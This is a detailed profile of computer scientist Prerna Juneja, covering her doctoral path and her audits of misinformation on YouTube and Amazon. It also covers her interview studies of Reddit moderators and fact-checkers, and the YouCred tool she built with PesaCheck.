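# Prerna Juneja: from auditing platforms for misinformation to testing AI companions

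## Education, doctoral training and appointment at Seattle University

Prerna Juneja is a computer scientist who measures what search engines, recommender systems and chatbots return to different kinds of users. She received her doctorate from the University of Washington Information School in 2023 and is an assistant professor of computer science at Seattle University, a private university in Washington State. Most of her published research concerns online misinformation, such as false claims about vaccines or elections, and how ranking and recommendation algorithms expose people to it. More recently, she has turned to language models. According to her website, she joined OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, a group of outside testers, in January 2024. She now leads a study of AI companions, chatbot apps designed for an emotional relationship.

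Her main method is the algorithm audit, in which researchers without access to a system's code test it by giving it controlled inputs and recording its outputs. She learned it as a doctoral student, after some years in industry.

### From Delhi to Virginia Tech

Juneja earned a master's degree in computer science at the Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology (IIIT) Delhi, then spent three years as a software engineer at Dell EMC, Dell's data-storage business. She worked on VPLEX, a storage product that keeps data continuously available and lets companies move it between machines. According to the Discovery Analytics Center's *DAC Student Spotlight* (2019), the company gave her four awards for this work between 2016 and 2018.

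Juneja moved to the United States for a PhD in computer science at Virginia Tech, probably in the autumn of 2018. *Social Data Research Fellowship* describes her as a third-year student in 2020, and her 2023 thesis acknowledgements mention five years of doctoral work. She told the Discovery Analytics Center, her research group at Virginia Tech, that she chose the university for its faculty in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how computers affect them. She already wanted an academic career.

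Juneja's adviser was Tanushree Mitra, then an assistant professor, who works on misinformation, hate groups and the credibility of online news. In *Tanu Mitra adds to 'powerhouse' studying misinformation* (Grass, 2020), Mitra described herself as an "unconventional computer scientist" whose problems usually start from psychology and sociology. By September 2019, Juneja had two projects under way. One was an audit of YouTube to learn whether a user's age, gender, location or viewing history affects how much misinformation the site returns. For the other, she interviewed Reddit moderators about how openly they explain their decisions.

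That month she also said publicly for the first time what the research was for. She hoped it would help make the case for search engines whose results are "ranked according to both relevance and credibility". Credibility is the harder of the two to rank by. A search company can estimate relevance from what people click and how long they stay, but this behavior doesn't show whether a page is credible, so somebody has to judge that. A more basic difficulty was that arguing for a ranking's repair requires knowing how much false material it surfaces, and for whom, and very little work existed on this. Mitra told Grass a year later that auditing algorithms for problematic content was still fairly new.

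### How an audit works

Outsiders need audits because they have few other ways to study platforms. Platforms keep their ranking code secret, and even the code would not be enough, because a recommender's output also depends on how its users behave. The Social Science Research Council has pointed out that private companies now hold much of the most relevant data on social life, which governments and nonprofits once gathered. Looking at one's own screen reveals little about what other people see, because of personalization (changes in a system's output that depend on who the user is or what the user did before). A company's own claim that its policy works is also weak evidence. After the 2020 US election, YouTube said that videos with false claims about the vote would not surface prominently in its searches and recommendations. Juneja later tested that claim.

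Her audits take two main forms. In the first, the researcher uses sock puppets, automated accounts that imitate users, and varies one trait at a time, such as location or viewing history. To test whether watching conspiracy videos leads YouTube to recommend more of them, for example, the researcher creates accounts with the same stated age, gender and location. One account watches only videos that promote a conspiracy theory, another only videos that debunk it, and another only neutral ones. All of them then run identical searches, and annotators label each result as promoting, neutral or debunking. If the account with the conspiratorial history receives more promoting videos than the others, the history is the obvious explanation.

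This reasoning assumes that identical users get identical results, but they often do not, because rankings shift from hour to hour and companies run experiments on their users. In her audit of Amazon, Juneja therefore added twin accounts set up exactly like the controls. Where a control and its twin seldom matched, she treated the result as inconclusive, because she could not tell personalization from noise.

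The second form is the crowd-sourced audit, which records what a platform shows to real participants' own accounts. For the election study, Juneja built a browser extension called TubeCapture and recruited 99 people of differing demographics and political affiliations to install it. The extension ran a fixed list of searches simultaneously in each participant's ordinary browser window and in an incognito window, where YouTube cannot detect that the person is signed in. The difference between the two sets of results estimates how much the platform tailors its results to that account.

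Sock puppet accounts don't behave like real users. An account that has watched only flat-earth videos is good evidence of what a system can recommend after extreme viewing, but much poorer evidence of how often this happens to users. Human participants have their own histories, but researchers can't assign those histories, so when two people receive different recommendations, the cause could be their age, politics or years of past viewing. The participants are also volunteers, and 99 is a small sample of YouTube's audience. A finding that appears under both designs deserves more weight than a finding from either alone.

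### The move to Seattle

Juneja changed universities in 2020 because her adviser did. Mitra saw a faculty post advertised at the University of Washington Information School in late 2019, and had recently started there when Grass interviewed her for an article dated 2 September 2020. He noted that Juneja and Shruti Phadke, another of Mitra's doctoral students, were also at the school by then, so the move most likely happened that summer. In *Towards Understanding and Defending Against Algorithmically Curated Misinformation*, Juneja (2023) thanked Mitra for bringing her to Seattle and introducing her to a field where she felt she belonged. Mitra has stayed at the school, which now lists her as an associate professor whose specialities include AI evaluations and AI safety.

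Changing universities also meant formally changing discipline, from computer science to information science, but the research continued. Mitra was attracted partly by the new university's Center for an Informed Public, which studies misinformation and made her a faculty member.

In September 2020 the Social Science Research Council, a US nonprofit that funds research, chose Juneja's work as one of fifteen projects in a new programme on social media data. The council announced her award as a Social Data Dissertation Fellowship, the doctoral track of the two in the programme, although her project page is listed under the name Social Data Research Fellowship. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, funded the grants, which totalled nearly $500,000 across the fifteen projects. The council asked this first group to focus on the coming US election and put every recommended project through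 a separate ethics review.

Juneja proposed a longitudinal study, which would follow the same systems over time. It would examine the role of three kinds of influence in amplifying misinformation: user attributes such as gender or political affiliation, actions such as clicking, liking and following, and outside events such as an election or a shooting. She also planned tools to run such audits automatically. Her completed audits cover the first two kinds of influence much more fully than the third. Researchers can easily give an account a new viewing history, but they cannot control outside events.

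### The dissertation

By the time of her formal proposal in February 2023, Juneja's plan went beyond auditing. In *Dissertation Proposal Defense*, Juneja (2023) treated misinformation as four problems. The first was algorithms, since ranking systems that optimize for engagement may surface false content, and she studied this in her audits of YouTube and Amazon. The second was content moderation, since platforms write rules against false content and may or may not enforce them, which she examined in her election audit. The third was fact-checking, for which she had interviewed 26 people in the field across four continents. The fourth was design, which she addressed with YouCred, a tool to help fact-checkers find and assess dubious videos on YouTube. Mitra chaired the supervisory committee, which also included Chirag Shah and Bill Howe of the Information School and Sean Munson of the university's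 department of human-centred design and engineering.

In her finished thesis, Juneja grouped the election audit with the other two, reducing the proposal's four threads to three. The audits show that algorithms bring misinformation to users under certain conditions, such as after a user watches a conspiratorial video or puts a misleading book in an Amazon cart. Fact-checkers, who counter such material, still search the platforms largely by hand, often guessing which words will turn up something false. Juneja therefore built them a tool, which the fact-checking organisation PesaCheck helped design and then used for nine months. She calls her approach socio-technical, by which she means that software will not improve fact-checking without changes in institutions, policy and access to public information.

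Juneja's audits measure how much misinformation platforms return, but not whether anyone believes it. To link exposure to harm, she relied on earlier research by others into how false information affects political and health-related behaviour. Measuring the size of that harm would require a different kind of study.

Audits of this kind also require someone to decide what is false. Juneja limited hers to topics where the mainstream view is known and backed by expert authorities or scientific research, such as the finding that vaccines do not cause autism. Several people then labelled each item, and the majority label became final. She drew on social epistemology to defend majority rule. This branch of philosophy treats knowledge as something groups produce and agreement as one route to truth. She conceded that the accepted truth about a topic may change with new information.

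Majority belief would be a poor general test of truth, but restricting the audit to settled topics mostly avoids this problem. The annotators decide only whether a given video promotes the claim about autism, and the judgement that the claim is false comes from medicine. This seems reasonable for an audit, though the method is of little use where experts still disagree, as they do in the first weeks of a new epidemic. For YouCred, Juneja left the verdicts to the fact-checkers and their organisations' own procedures.

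This work still reflects the aim she stated in 2019, though that aim had shifted. She built a tool for people who check the results of existing search engines, rather than a search engine that ranks results by credibility.

In June 2023, the month before she defended her thesis, Juneja received the University of Washington's Graduate School Medal. According to the Graduate School's *Prerna Juneja receives this year's Graduate School Medal Award* (2023), the medal goes to one graduate student whose scholarship and commitment to the community promote social change. Juneja writes on her website that nobody from the Information School had won it for almost a decade. She told the Graduate School that the recognition felt especially good because the award "is all about social impact".

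### Where she publishes

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, where reviewers judge full papers before accepting them. Hiring committees in the field treat these papers much as committees in other disciplines treat journal articles. Three conferences recur in Juneja's record. CHI, the Conference on Human Factors in Computing Systems, is the leading meeting in human-computer interaction. CSCW, on Computer-Supported Cooperative Work and Social Computing, is the main venue for research on how people work and talk together through computers. ICWSM, the International Conference on Web and Social Media, draws computer scientists and social scientists who analyse online platforms. In 2020 CHI accepted about 24% of submissions and ICWSM about 17%.

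The first YouTube audit, which Juneja wrote with Mitra and a fellow student, Eslam Hussein, appeared at CSCW in 2020. The election audit followed at CHI in 2023. She had two more papers at CHI in 2024, and ICWSM accepted a comparison of YouTube searches in the United States and South Africa for its 2025 meeting. The author index lists at least 12 papers under the name *Prerna Juneja* between 2015 and 2024. Acceptance at these venues means that specialists found the methods sound enough to publish, not that anyone has repeated the experiments, which is difficult when the platform under test keeps changing.

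### Seattle University

Juneja became an assistant professor at Seattle University between her defence in July 2023 and January 2024, when one of her papers listed the new affiliation. She most likely started in the autumn term of 2023. She describes her current field as responsible AI. By this she means checking algorithms for bias and designing systems that people can understand, trust and control. A National Science Foundation (NSF) grant for early-career researchers, *Exploring the Dynamics and Quality of Interactions with AI Companion Applications*, funds her research on AI companions. The NSF also labels the grant as research at a mainly undergraduate institution, where professors have few or no doctoral students to run experiments and undergraduates often do the work instead.

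Juneja had mentored students before she joined Seattle University. In her thesis she called mentoring the most rewarding part of her doctorate and thanked ten of her students by name. One was Hayoung Jung, a University of Washington undergraduate who was working with her in the summer of 2023 on the paper comparing the United States and South Africa that ICWSM later accepted. There is little public information about her classroom teaching, and no public list of her courses.

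## Auditing YouTube and Amazon for misinformation

Juneja and her colleagues collected the data for four audits between 2019 and 2023. Hussein, Juneja and Mitra (2020) published the first, on YouTube, as *Measuring Misinformation in Video Search Platforms*. An audit of Amazon followed in 2021, then two more of YouTube, one on election fraud claims and one on COVID-19. The figures describe the platforms in those years and don't show how either company ranks things today.

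### Choosing queries, accounts and labels

What an audit can find depends largely on the searches it uses. Juneja explains in her thesis that the team behind the first study took conspiracy theories from Wikipedia and earlier research, then dropped any whose truth was unsettled. They excluded the disappearance of Malaysia Airlines flight MH370, for example, because the official investigations were inconclusive. They kept the five that people had searched for most on YouTube between 2016 and 2018, according to Google Trends, a public record of search interest. These were 9/11, chemtrails (the belief that aircraft spray harmful chemicals), the flat earth, the moon landings and vaccines. The team then drew 49 short queries from popular search suggestions. Some, like "moon hoax", lean towards the conspiracy, while others, like "vaccines", do not.

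To test age and gender, the team created eight Google accounts, one for each combination of two genders and four age groups. To test location, they ran searches from states where interest in a topic was high or low, such as Montana and New Jersey for the flat earth. To test viewing history, they first had each account watch 20 popular videos that all promoted misinformation, all debunked it or were all neutral. The study used more than 150 accounts.

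The researchers also tried to rule out other reasons why two accounts might see different things. All the accounts used the same browser version on identical machines and searched at the same time. They waited 20 minutes between searches because earlier work on Google had found that one search could affect another made within about 11 minutes.

The last step was labelling the videos. Six people labelled 25 videos separately and discussed the results until they agreed on rules. Two authors then labelled 158 videos independently and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect. They divided the remaining videos between them. Of 2,943 distinct videos, 462 promoted a conspiracy theory, 501 debunked one and 1,980 were neutral. A video promoting a conspiracy theory counted as misinformation even if it was unrelated to the search, such as one about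 the Kennedy assassination that turned up under 9/11.

### Scoring a page of results

A false video in first place matters more than one in tenth, so the YouTube team weighted each label by its rank. A promoting video has a label *x* of +1, a neutral one 0 and a debunking one −1. On a page of *n* results, the video at rank *r* gets a weight of *n* − *r* + 1, and the score is

Σ *x*ᵣ(*n* − *r* + 1) ÷ [*n*(*n* + 1)/2]

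Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the score between −1 (every video debunks) and +1 (every video promotes). Suppose five results have the labels +1, 0, −1, 0, +1. Their weights are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, so the score is (5 − 3 + 1)/15 = 0.2. If the first and third videos swap places, the same five videos score (−5 + 3 + 1)/15, or about −0.07, which leans slightly towards debunking.

For Amazon, Juneja and Mitra (2021) used a different measure in *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation*. It separates the choice of products from their order. Input bias is the plain average of the labels. Output bias is the average of the running averages, taken at rank 1, then ranks 1 to 2, and so on down the page. Ranking bias is output bias minus input bias. In the example, input bias is 0.2 in either order because the items are the same. The swap lowers output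 bias from 0.34 to −0.26 and ranking bias from 0.14 to −0.46.

The Amazon measure, output bias, is probably closer to how people read search results. Juneja and Mitra cite an estimate that the first three results attract 75% of clicks. On a page of ten, output bias gives those three places 63% of the weight, while the YouTube score gives them 49%. A score near zero is ambiguous under either measure, because it could come from ten neutral items or from a mixture of false items and rebuttals.

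### What viewing history did on YouTube

For brand-new accounts, age, gender and location made no significant difference to the amount of misinformation in search results. Once the accounts had a viewing history, differences appeared, mainly in recommendations. The team recorded two kinds of recommendations: the top five videos listed beside the one playing, and the "up next" video that YouTube plays automatically. In the table, ">" means accounts with the history on the left received more misinformation.

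| Topic | Top five recommendations | Up-next video |
|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | Promoting > neutral; promoting > debunking | Promoting > neutral; promoting > debunking |
| Chemtrails | Promoting > neutral > debunking | Promoting > debunking |
| Flat earth | Neutral > promoting; debunking > promoting | Promoting > debunking > neutral |
| Moon landings | Promoting > neutral; debunking > neutral | Debunking > neutral |
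| Vaccines | Neutral > promoting; debunking > promoting | Debunking > neutral > promoting |

In *Investigating the impact of personalization on misinformation present in algorithmically curated content*, a short workshop version of the study, Juneja and Mitra (2020) reported a filter bubble in recommendations for every topic except vaccines. In a filter bubble, a system responds to a user's past actions by showing them more and more of the same kind of content. The detailed results seem to support a narrower claim. The pattern is clear for 9/11 and chemtrails. For the flat earth, it holds for the up-next video but reverses in the top five recommendations. For the moon landings, accounts that had watched debunking videos also received more misinformation than neutral accounts.

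On vaccines, YouTube seems to have steered viewers away from false material. Only 1.2% of the top-five recommendations and 0.5% of up-next videos promoted vaccine hesitancy. Juneja attributed this to YouTube's promise in early 2019 to curb such content, and concluded that the company was fixing topics one at a time as critics raised them. The search results fit that conclusion, since chemtrails, which the promise did not name, had the most misinformation. The results for 9/11 fit less well, because the promise covered that topic and it still had the worst recommendations of the five topics.

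The evidence on gender is weaker. Male accounts received more misinformation than female accounts in seven of eight significant comparisons, and in four of those the accounts had watched only neutral videos. But there are 225 possible comparisons across five topics, three histories, three kinds of output and five age groupings. If the team ran them all, about eleven would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. One result, for flat-earth viewers aged 50 or over, is too strong to dismiss as chance in this way. However, there was only one account for each combination of age, gender and history on a topic, so that result compares one male account with one female account. The study also had no twin accounts to measure noise.

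The team found one filter bubble in search. Accounts that had watched anti-vaccine videos got more such videos in their vaccine results. The effect was only just significant (p = 0.04) and disappeared under the rank-weighted score.

An independent group later repeated the study. In *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2022), Tomlein and colleagues had automated accounts watch videos promoting misinformation and then videos debunking it, to see whether a filter bubble formed and whether it would burst. They used the same topics and compared their results with those from 2019. They found no filter bubble in search and no significant change in the amount of misinformation in search results, despite YouTube's policy changes in between. YouTube might have removed the vaccine effect by then, but the effect was so marginal that it may never have existed. According to Juneja, Bhuiyan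 and Mitra (2023), in *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies*, the re-audit found that recommendations had got worse for some topics, including vaccines and 9/11, which would mean that the most encouraging result of the first audit lasted less than two years.

### Clicking and shopping on Amazon

Juneja led the Amazon audit and labelled 3,367 of its 4,997 products herself. Three crowd workers labelled each of the others. In the first part of the audit, in May 2020, automated browsers with no history ran 48 vaccine-related queries a day for 15 days, under each of Amazon's five sort orders. Of the 36,000 results, 10.47% promoted health misinformation and 8.99% debunked it. Books and e-books made up nearly two thirds of the misinformative products, and the rest included T-shirts with anti-vaccine slogans and supplements with unapproved medical claims.

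Sorting by average customer review gave the highest misinformation bias, probably because people who buy anti-vaccine books tend to like them. *Dissolving Illusions*, which the team labelled as misinformation, had 4.9 stars from 953 ratings, while *Deadly Choices*, a book about the dangers of the anti-vaccine movement, had 4.2 stars from 223. Sorting by newest arrivals was the only option that leaned towards debunking. Some of the worst scores came from queries such as "anti vaccine books", for which anti-vaccine books are arguably the right results. It is harder to excuse the results for the query "vaccine", which had an output bias of 0.99, almost the maximum, under one sort order.

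The 10.47% counted as misinformation includes not only anti-vaccine products but also books that promote alternatives to conventional medicine, such as *Herbal Antibiotics*. However, Juneja and Mitra treated all medicines as neutral without checking the claims made for them, and they regard their count as a lower bound.

The second part tested the effect of a shopper's own actions. For a week in August 2020, 36 accounts each repeated one kind of action daily, such as searching for a book, clicking on it or adding it to a cart. Each account used only misinformative, only neutral or only debunking books. Four more accounts, two controls and their twins, ran the same vaccine queries but took none of these actions. The team did not buy anything or write fake reviews, to avoid harming sellers or misleading shoppers.

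Searching alone did not change an account's homepage, but clicking did. By the fourth day, all the homepage recommendations the team analysed for accounts that clicked on misinformative books were misinformative too. Accounts that also added those books to a cart saw less misinformation on their homepages, which surprised the team. They suggested that Amazon pushes products harder when a shopper shows interest without committing to buy. Another possibility is that extra products diluted the score. Adding to a cart triggers another set of recommendations, "Inspired by your shopping trends", and the team averaged across every set on the page.

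The team could only partly determine whether account history also changes search results. History made no difference under three sort orders. Under "featured", Amazon's default and so probably the order most shoppers see, identical accounts got such different results that the team could not isolate any effect. The team also acknowledges that few real shoppers would be as single-minded as these accounts.

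### Election claims and real accounts

For the election study, which Juneja also led, the 99 volunteers provided viewing histories that no bot could imitate. About 39% were Democrats, 34% independents and 26% Republicans. Over nine days, the browser extension ran 88 searches about the 2020 US election and opened 45 starting videos, some supporting claims of election fraud, some opposing them and some neutral. It played each starting video for two minutes, then followed YouTube's up-next recommendations five videos deep. Every three days it deleted the history it had created, to keep one set of videos from affecting the next and to avoid leaving participants with worse recommendations.

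In search, YouTube had largely kept its promise about false election claims. Results varied little between users, and more videos opposed the fraud claims than supported them, even for queries that assumed fraud. Up-next recommendations varied much more from person to person, and starting from a video that supported the claims still led to a small number of others like it. The bot studies had also broadly found that search did better than recommendations. The users' histories were real but the viewing was scripted, so the study measured what YouTube would offer these people if they watched such a video, not how often they watch one.

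The small share of videos supporting election misinformation is hard to measure reliably. The extension collected about 47,000 distinct videos, too many to label by hand, so the team trained a classifier, a program that learns to label from examples, which was 91% accurate. In the final dataset, 431 videos were labelled as supporting election misinformation and 43,041 as unrelated to the election. Wrongly labelling just 1% of the unrelated videos as supportive would produce about 430 false cases.

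Labelling the videos by hand was also difficult. After several discussions, Juneja and an undergraduate assistant still disagreed on about a third of their first 196 videos, and they consulted other researchers to settle the rules. Juneja and colleagues disclose that everyone who shaped those rules leaned left or centre-left, which may have affected their judgement. This matters more for election fraud than for the flat earth, because belief in election fraud claims follows party lines.

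### The United States and South Africa

Nearly all of this work concerned American users, so *Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions* (Jung, Juneja and Mitra, 2024) compared YouTube searches about COVID-19 in the United States and South Africa. Juneja had mentored the lead author, Hayoung Jung. From 30 January to 9 February 2023, bots in three cities in each country ran 48 queries under four sort orders and collected about 915,000 results. Each bot had a twin so that the team could measure noise. The team first tried faking the bots' coordinates, but found that YouTube relies on IP addresses for location, so they rented local ones.

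Misinformation made up 31.55% of the top-ten results, and videos opposing it 36.03%. The first figure doesn't measure how much of what people saw about COVID-19 was false, because the team drew many of its queries from the tags on misleading videos and from keywords that fact-checkers at PesaCheck use to find them. The figure also combines results from all four sort orders. Results leaned towards misinformation when sorted by upload date or rating, but against it in both countries when sorted by relevance, the default.

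South African bots got significantly more misinformation than American bots in the top ten and top twenty results, but American bots got more in the top forty and top fifty. Jung and colleagues infer that YouTube was demoting false videos in the United States rather than deleting them.

The gap was consistent but small. Under the default order, the average rank-weighted score was −0.21 in South Africa and −0.26 in the United States. All 30 South African readings, from three cities over ten days, were higher than all 30 American ones, which is why the study reports a large effect size. But replacing a single neutral video in eighth place with a false one would change the score by roughly the same 0.05. South Africa did worse on three of the eight topics, including vaccine contents, and the United States on one. The study's classifier mislabelled about 15% of videos, though further checks were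 run to see whether the findings held despite these errors. All the queries were in English, which about 10% of South Africans speak as their first language at home, so the study did not test whether YouTube moderates less well in the country's other languages.

### Advice to the platforms

Juneja's advice to YouTube follows mostly from the uneven results across topics. She wants the platform to take one general approach to misinformation instead of fixing whichever topic is in the news, and to start with the false claims that could do the most harm. Because recommendations tended to follow what an account had watched, she suggests offering debunking videos to people who watch videos promoting misinformation, and telling users which past videos led to a recommendation. She also proposes adjusting recommendations for vulnerable groups, giving men as an example, but the gender comparisons behind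 this proposal are probably too fragile to support it.

For Amazon, Juneja and Mitra propose a meter on vaccine searches showing how far the results lean towards misinformation, and a notice on books by authors known for anti-vaccine work. They also want the company to stop accepting payment to promote such products, because they found 98 of them among sponsored recommendations. This last change looks the easiest to justify, since it would end only the paid promotion and leave the books on sale. For the meter, someone would have to keep labelling an enormous and changing catalogue, so they suggest starting with the most searched vaccine topics. They mention banning anti-vaccine products outright as an extreme short-term option.

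The comparison with South Africa led Jung, Juneja and Mitra to call on YouTube to regulate its algorithms consistently across regions. Whatever the size of the gap, a company that can keep false health claims out of the top results in Los Angeles has no obvious reason to do it less well in Johannesburg. But consistency is a modest standard, because YouTube could meet it by letting American results get worse. Location also made a difference within the United States, where bots in Houston received more misinformation than those in Los Angeles.

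## Studying and building tools with fact-checkers, moderators and users

An audit can show that YouTube recommends a false video, but not what would help the people who deal with it. Juneja has studied those people alongside her audits since 2019, beginning with Reddit moderators. She turned to fact-checkers when she began looking for defences against misinformation and realised that most researchers in the area did not work with fact-checkers. She told the University of Washington Graduate School that she wanted to understand their methods and problems "so that we can build designs that cater to their needs".

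### What a small set of interviews can establish

In her semi-structured interviews, she prepares the topics but follows up on whatever the participant raises. She often asks people to share their screen and work through a real case. She then codes the transcripts, attaching short labels to passages and grouping the labels into themes. In co-design, future users also help decide what a tool should do and criticise each version of it.

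Such studies usually involve a few dozen people at most, which can be enough to discover a problem but is far too few to show how common it is. If one person in five has some difficulty, a random group of 12 will include at least one of them about 93% of the time (1 − 0.8¹² ≈ 0.93). But if 10 people in a random 12 hold some view, the 95% confidence interval for its share of the population runs from about 52% to 98%. Juneja's participants were not chosen at random, so her counts are even less certain. It makes more sense to judge her studies by whether she sought out different kinds of people, whether anyone else checked the coding and, for a tool, whether people kept using it in their ordinary work.

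### Reddit moderators and the Santa Clara Principles

Volunteers do much of the moderation on Reddit, where each topic-based community, or subreddit, has its own moderators and rules. In 2018 Reddit announced that it was aligning its practices with the Santa Clara Principles. Under these principles, platforms should publish how much they remove, tell users what they removed and why, and offer an appeal. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2020), Juneja and her co-authors examined whether the volunteer moderators followed the principles too.

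The study used public moderation logs from 204 subreddits, collected over five months. The logs recorded more than half a million removals, some by people and some by AutoModerator, a program that applies rules set by the moderators. Subreddits often used AutoModerator to remove newcomers' posts for lack of karma, the score that users earn from other people's votes, and to catch uncivil posts with keyword lists. The subreddits neither notified the users nor mentioned these practices in their rules, so a newcomer could follow every published rule and still lose a post without learning why.

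The team also interviewed 13 moderators, who were divided about how transparent they should be. They had no standard process for appeals, and the design of Reddit's site and app often made it hard to explain a removal. A better interface would help only moderators who want to explain their decisions. Some secrecy can be justified, since publishing a list of banned words shows people how to evade it, but this hardly justifies hiding a post's removal.

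Moderation logs are private unless a community publishes them, so the sample may be unusual. A later study of moderators' work, *All That's Happening behind the Scenes* (2022), drew partly on logs published by a bot that subreddits can install, and none of those logs came from large subreddits. Juneja's sample may also lack large subreddits. But communities that publish their logs are probably more open than most, which makes the lack of notice more striking. The 13 interviews are weaker evidence about what moderators in general think. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2025) surveyed 110 moderators about a single tool, the queue for reviewing reported posts, and found that practices varied widely.

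### How fact-checkers work

For *Human and technological infrastructures of fact-checking* (2022), Juneja and Mitra interviewed 26 people from 16 organisations and newsroom teams in North America, Europe, Asia and Africa. (The abstract of Juneja's thesis gives 14 organisations.) They first found editors and fact-checkers through Twitter profiles and Mitra's existing contacts. In the early conversations they learned of other jobs that earlier research had mostly missed, so they asked participants to introduce them to the people who did those jobs.

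They identified six roles in fact-checking. Editors choose topics and check the finished work. External fact-checkers monitor social media and speeches for dubious claims and investigate them, while in-house fact-checkers correct errors in their own publication's stories. Social media managers try to get people to read the results. Investigators and researchers study longer campaigns, such as the coordinated hashtags that attacked William Ruto, then Kenya's deputy president, in 2020. "Advocators" press governments and companies for better public information. The British organisation Full Fact, for example, gave evidence to a House of Commons committee about health statistics.

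The public rarely sees this policy and investigative work, but ordinary fact-checking depends on it. One participant said in 2020 that Kenya's latest demographic and health survey dated from 2014 and was too old to use. Another said official data came as a PDF or even a photograph, which someone had to turn into a spreadsheet before using it. Six fact-checkers in African countries and the Balkans said the information they needed was not public and was slow and difficult to get from officials. Some claims went unchecked for lack of sources.

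The quality of a country's data can vary by subject. In DW Akademie's *In Africa, fact-checkers need a local perspective* (2020), Eric Mugendi, then managing editor of the fact-checking organisation PesaCheck, said that Kenya's government regularly published budget documents. His staff still had to extract the figures, clean them and check that they were genuine.

Fact-checkers also depend on the platforms they monitor. Facebook gives its partners a queue of posts to check, which influences the claims they investigate. It once removed a fact-check about abortion after Republican senators complained. Juneja asks in her thesis whether fact-checkers should receive more money from companies that use their work. The job can be distressing. One participant found a post showing their own photograph with the caption "this is your censor".

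Most of the organisations belonged to the International Fact-Checking Network, which sets common standards, or worked closely with its members. Smaller or less formal groups may work differently. The study is good evidence that these six roles exist, but not that a typical organisation has all of them. Several organisations in the sample lacked at least one.

### Why better software is not enough

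The fact-checkers already had plenty of software, and one showed the researchers about 15 tools. They wanted help with tedious jobs such as monitoring platforms or transcribing videos in regional languages, but they were wary of systems that would decide what was true without showing how. A *Washington Post* editor said that alerts from an automated service at Duke University had helped find something to check perhaps ten times in several years.

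Juneja thinks technology alone cannot improve fact-checking, largely because of the state of public data. An automated checker has to compare a claim with a reliable source, and it has none if a government has not collected the figures or will not release them. A machine-learning model trained on poor data will also perform poorly.

This argument is strongest for claims about local statistics, because software can't supply the results of a health survey that nobody has carried out. It matters less for a video that blames vaccines for autism. The evidence against that claim is widely available, and the harder task is to find and answer such videos quickly, which software could make much easier. Better transcription may also have resolved some of the complaints participants made around 2020.

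### YouCred, a tool for finding false videos

Juneja developed YouCred, her own attempt at a better tool, with PesaCheck. PesaCheck is based in Kenya and works across Africa. It began in 2016 by covering Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, and its managing editor works from Kenya. The University of Washington Graduate School's article mistakenly places it in South Africa, probably because its parent, Code for Africa, is registered there. Juneja's thesis calls PesaCheck Africa's largest indigenous fact-checking organisation and does not tie it to South Africa.

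She first interviewed seven people at PesaCheck and two fact-checkers from other organisations. They had to guess at search terms, and YouTube's top results were usually from mainstream news channels. One said they were checking fewer YouTube videos because misinformation was so hard to find. The ranking that protects ordinary viewers also hinders people who are looking for falsehoods. This fits her election audit, which found that YouTube's search did fairly well on false claims.

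Between May 2021 and June 2023 Juneja held about 38 meetings with PesaCheck. The resulting tool starts with "seed" videos, which are videos on a topic that a fact-checker already knows or suspects to be false. One is enough, though she recommended at least three. YouCred then suggests search terms from four sources:

1. The tags that creators attach to their videos, which viewers do not normally see. For Ebola, these included "population control" and "red pill revolution".
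2. Google Trends, for both the most and the least popular searches on the topic. Rare searches matter because conspiracy theorists can exploit terms for which little reliable material exists.
3. The transcripts of the seed videos. A standard formula picks out words that are frequent in one transcript but rare across the collection.
4. YouTube's autocomplete suggestions.

Fact-checkers choose among the terms, edit the query and can limit it by date, language or region. YouCred leaves out 46 mainstream news channels that PesaCheck considers credible. It shows the results of several queries side by side, with a graph of each video's views and publication date, so fact-checkers can spot videos that are spreading. They can preview a video, save it for review or block it from later searches if it is harmless.

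On the review page, the video plays beside its transcript, title and description. The fact-checker highlights a suspect claim, adds notes and sources, and gives it a label such as "false" or "missing context". The video gets its own label, since a mostly accurate video may contain one false claim. YouCred stores the claims in a shared database, where colleagues can see whether someone is already working on a claim.

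PesaCheck used the tool from September 2022 to May 2023. Use was low in the first month because fact-checkers had to enter seed videos through spreadsheets, so Juneja built a browser extension that let them add a video with a few clicks. Use rose in November, then fell around the new year because of an office closure and server trouble. Ebola was the most monitored topic. Fact-checkers saved 45 videos for review during the trial, about five a month.

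In interviews afterwards, six PesaCheck staff said that YouCred saved time and suggested searches they would not have thought of. But four of the six had regularly attended the design meetings, and Juneja, who built the tool, ran the interviews. She did not measure how long the work took with and without the tool, or report how many of the 45 videos led to published fact-checks. The trial is decent evidence that PesaCheck found YouCred useful enough to keep using for nine months, but it is much less clear whether the tool would suit an organisation that had not helped design it.

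There is no public evidence that PesaCheck still uses YouCred. An undated description of PesaCheck's work, on a development version of its website, names several other tools but not YouCred, and Juneja's list of news up to December 2025 does not mention it either. The browser extension has a page in the Chrome Web Store, but this does not show that PesaCheck uses it. The tool may well have fallen out of use. Juneja warned in her thesis that research software needs maintenance after its funding ends. YouCred also depended on YouTube's data service, where fact-checkers often used up their daily allowance of requests, and YouTube did not answer Juneja's application for a larger one.

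### Helping users judge what they find

Juneja has also studied people who don't check information for a living. In *Dissecting users' needs for search result explanations*, Juneja, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked whether people want search engines to explain their results. Her co-authors worked at Dataminr, a company that detects breaking events in public data. In September 2022 she interviewed 12 Americans without a technical background about six kinds of search.

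Ten of the 12 participants thought explanations were unhelpful when they wanted a single fact, such as an election date. Nine thought they were very helpful for learning about a broad subject, such as the war in Ukraine. Participants cared most about explanations for complex or high-stakes searches, especially medical ones, and for searches about products or places they would deal with themselves. One wanted to know why a site appeared for a question about blood pressure, but didn't need to know why one appeared for a cake recipe. They found Google's existing explanations too obvious, though they liked being able to give feedback on results.

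No participant asked for explanations until Juneja raised them in the interview, even though an earlier survey had introduced the idea. Participants asked for page previews, publication dates and signs that a source was trustworthy. Two never really understood what an explanation was, so their ratings mean little. The study defined explanations very broadly, as anything that makes a system more understandable. Much of the apparent demand may therefore be for help judging credibility rather than understanding how the ranking works. Juneja did all the coding herself, so no second reader checked the themes.

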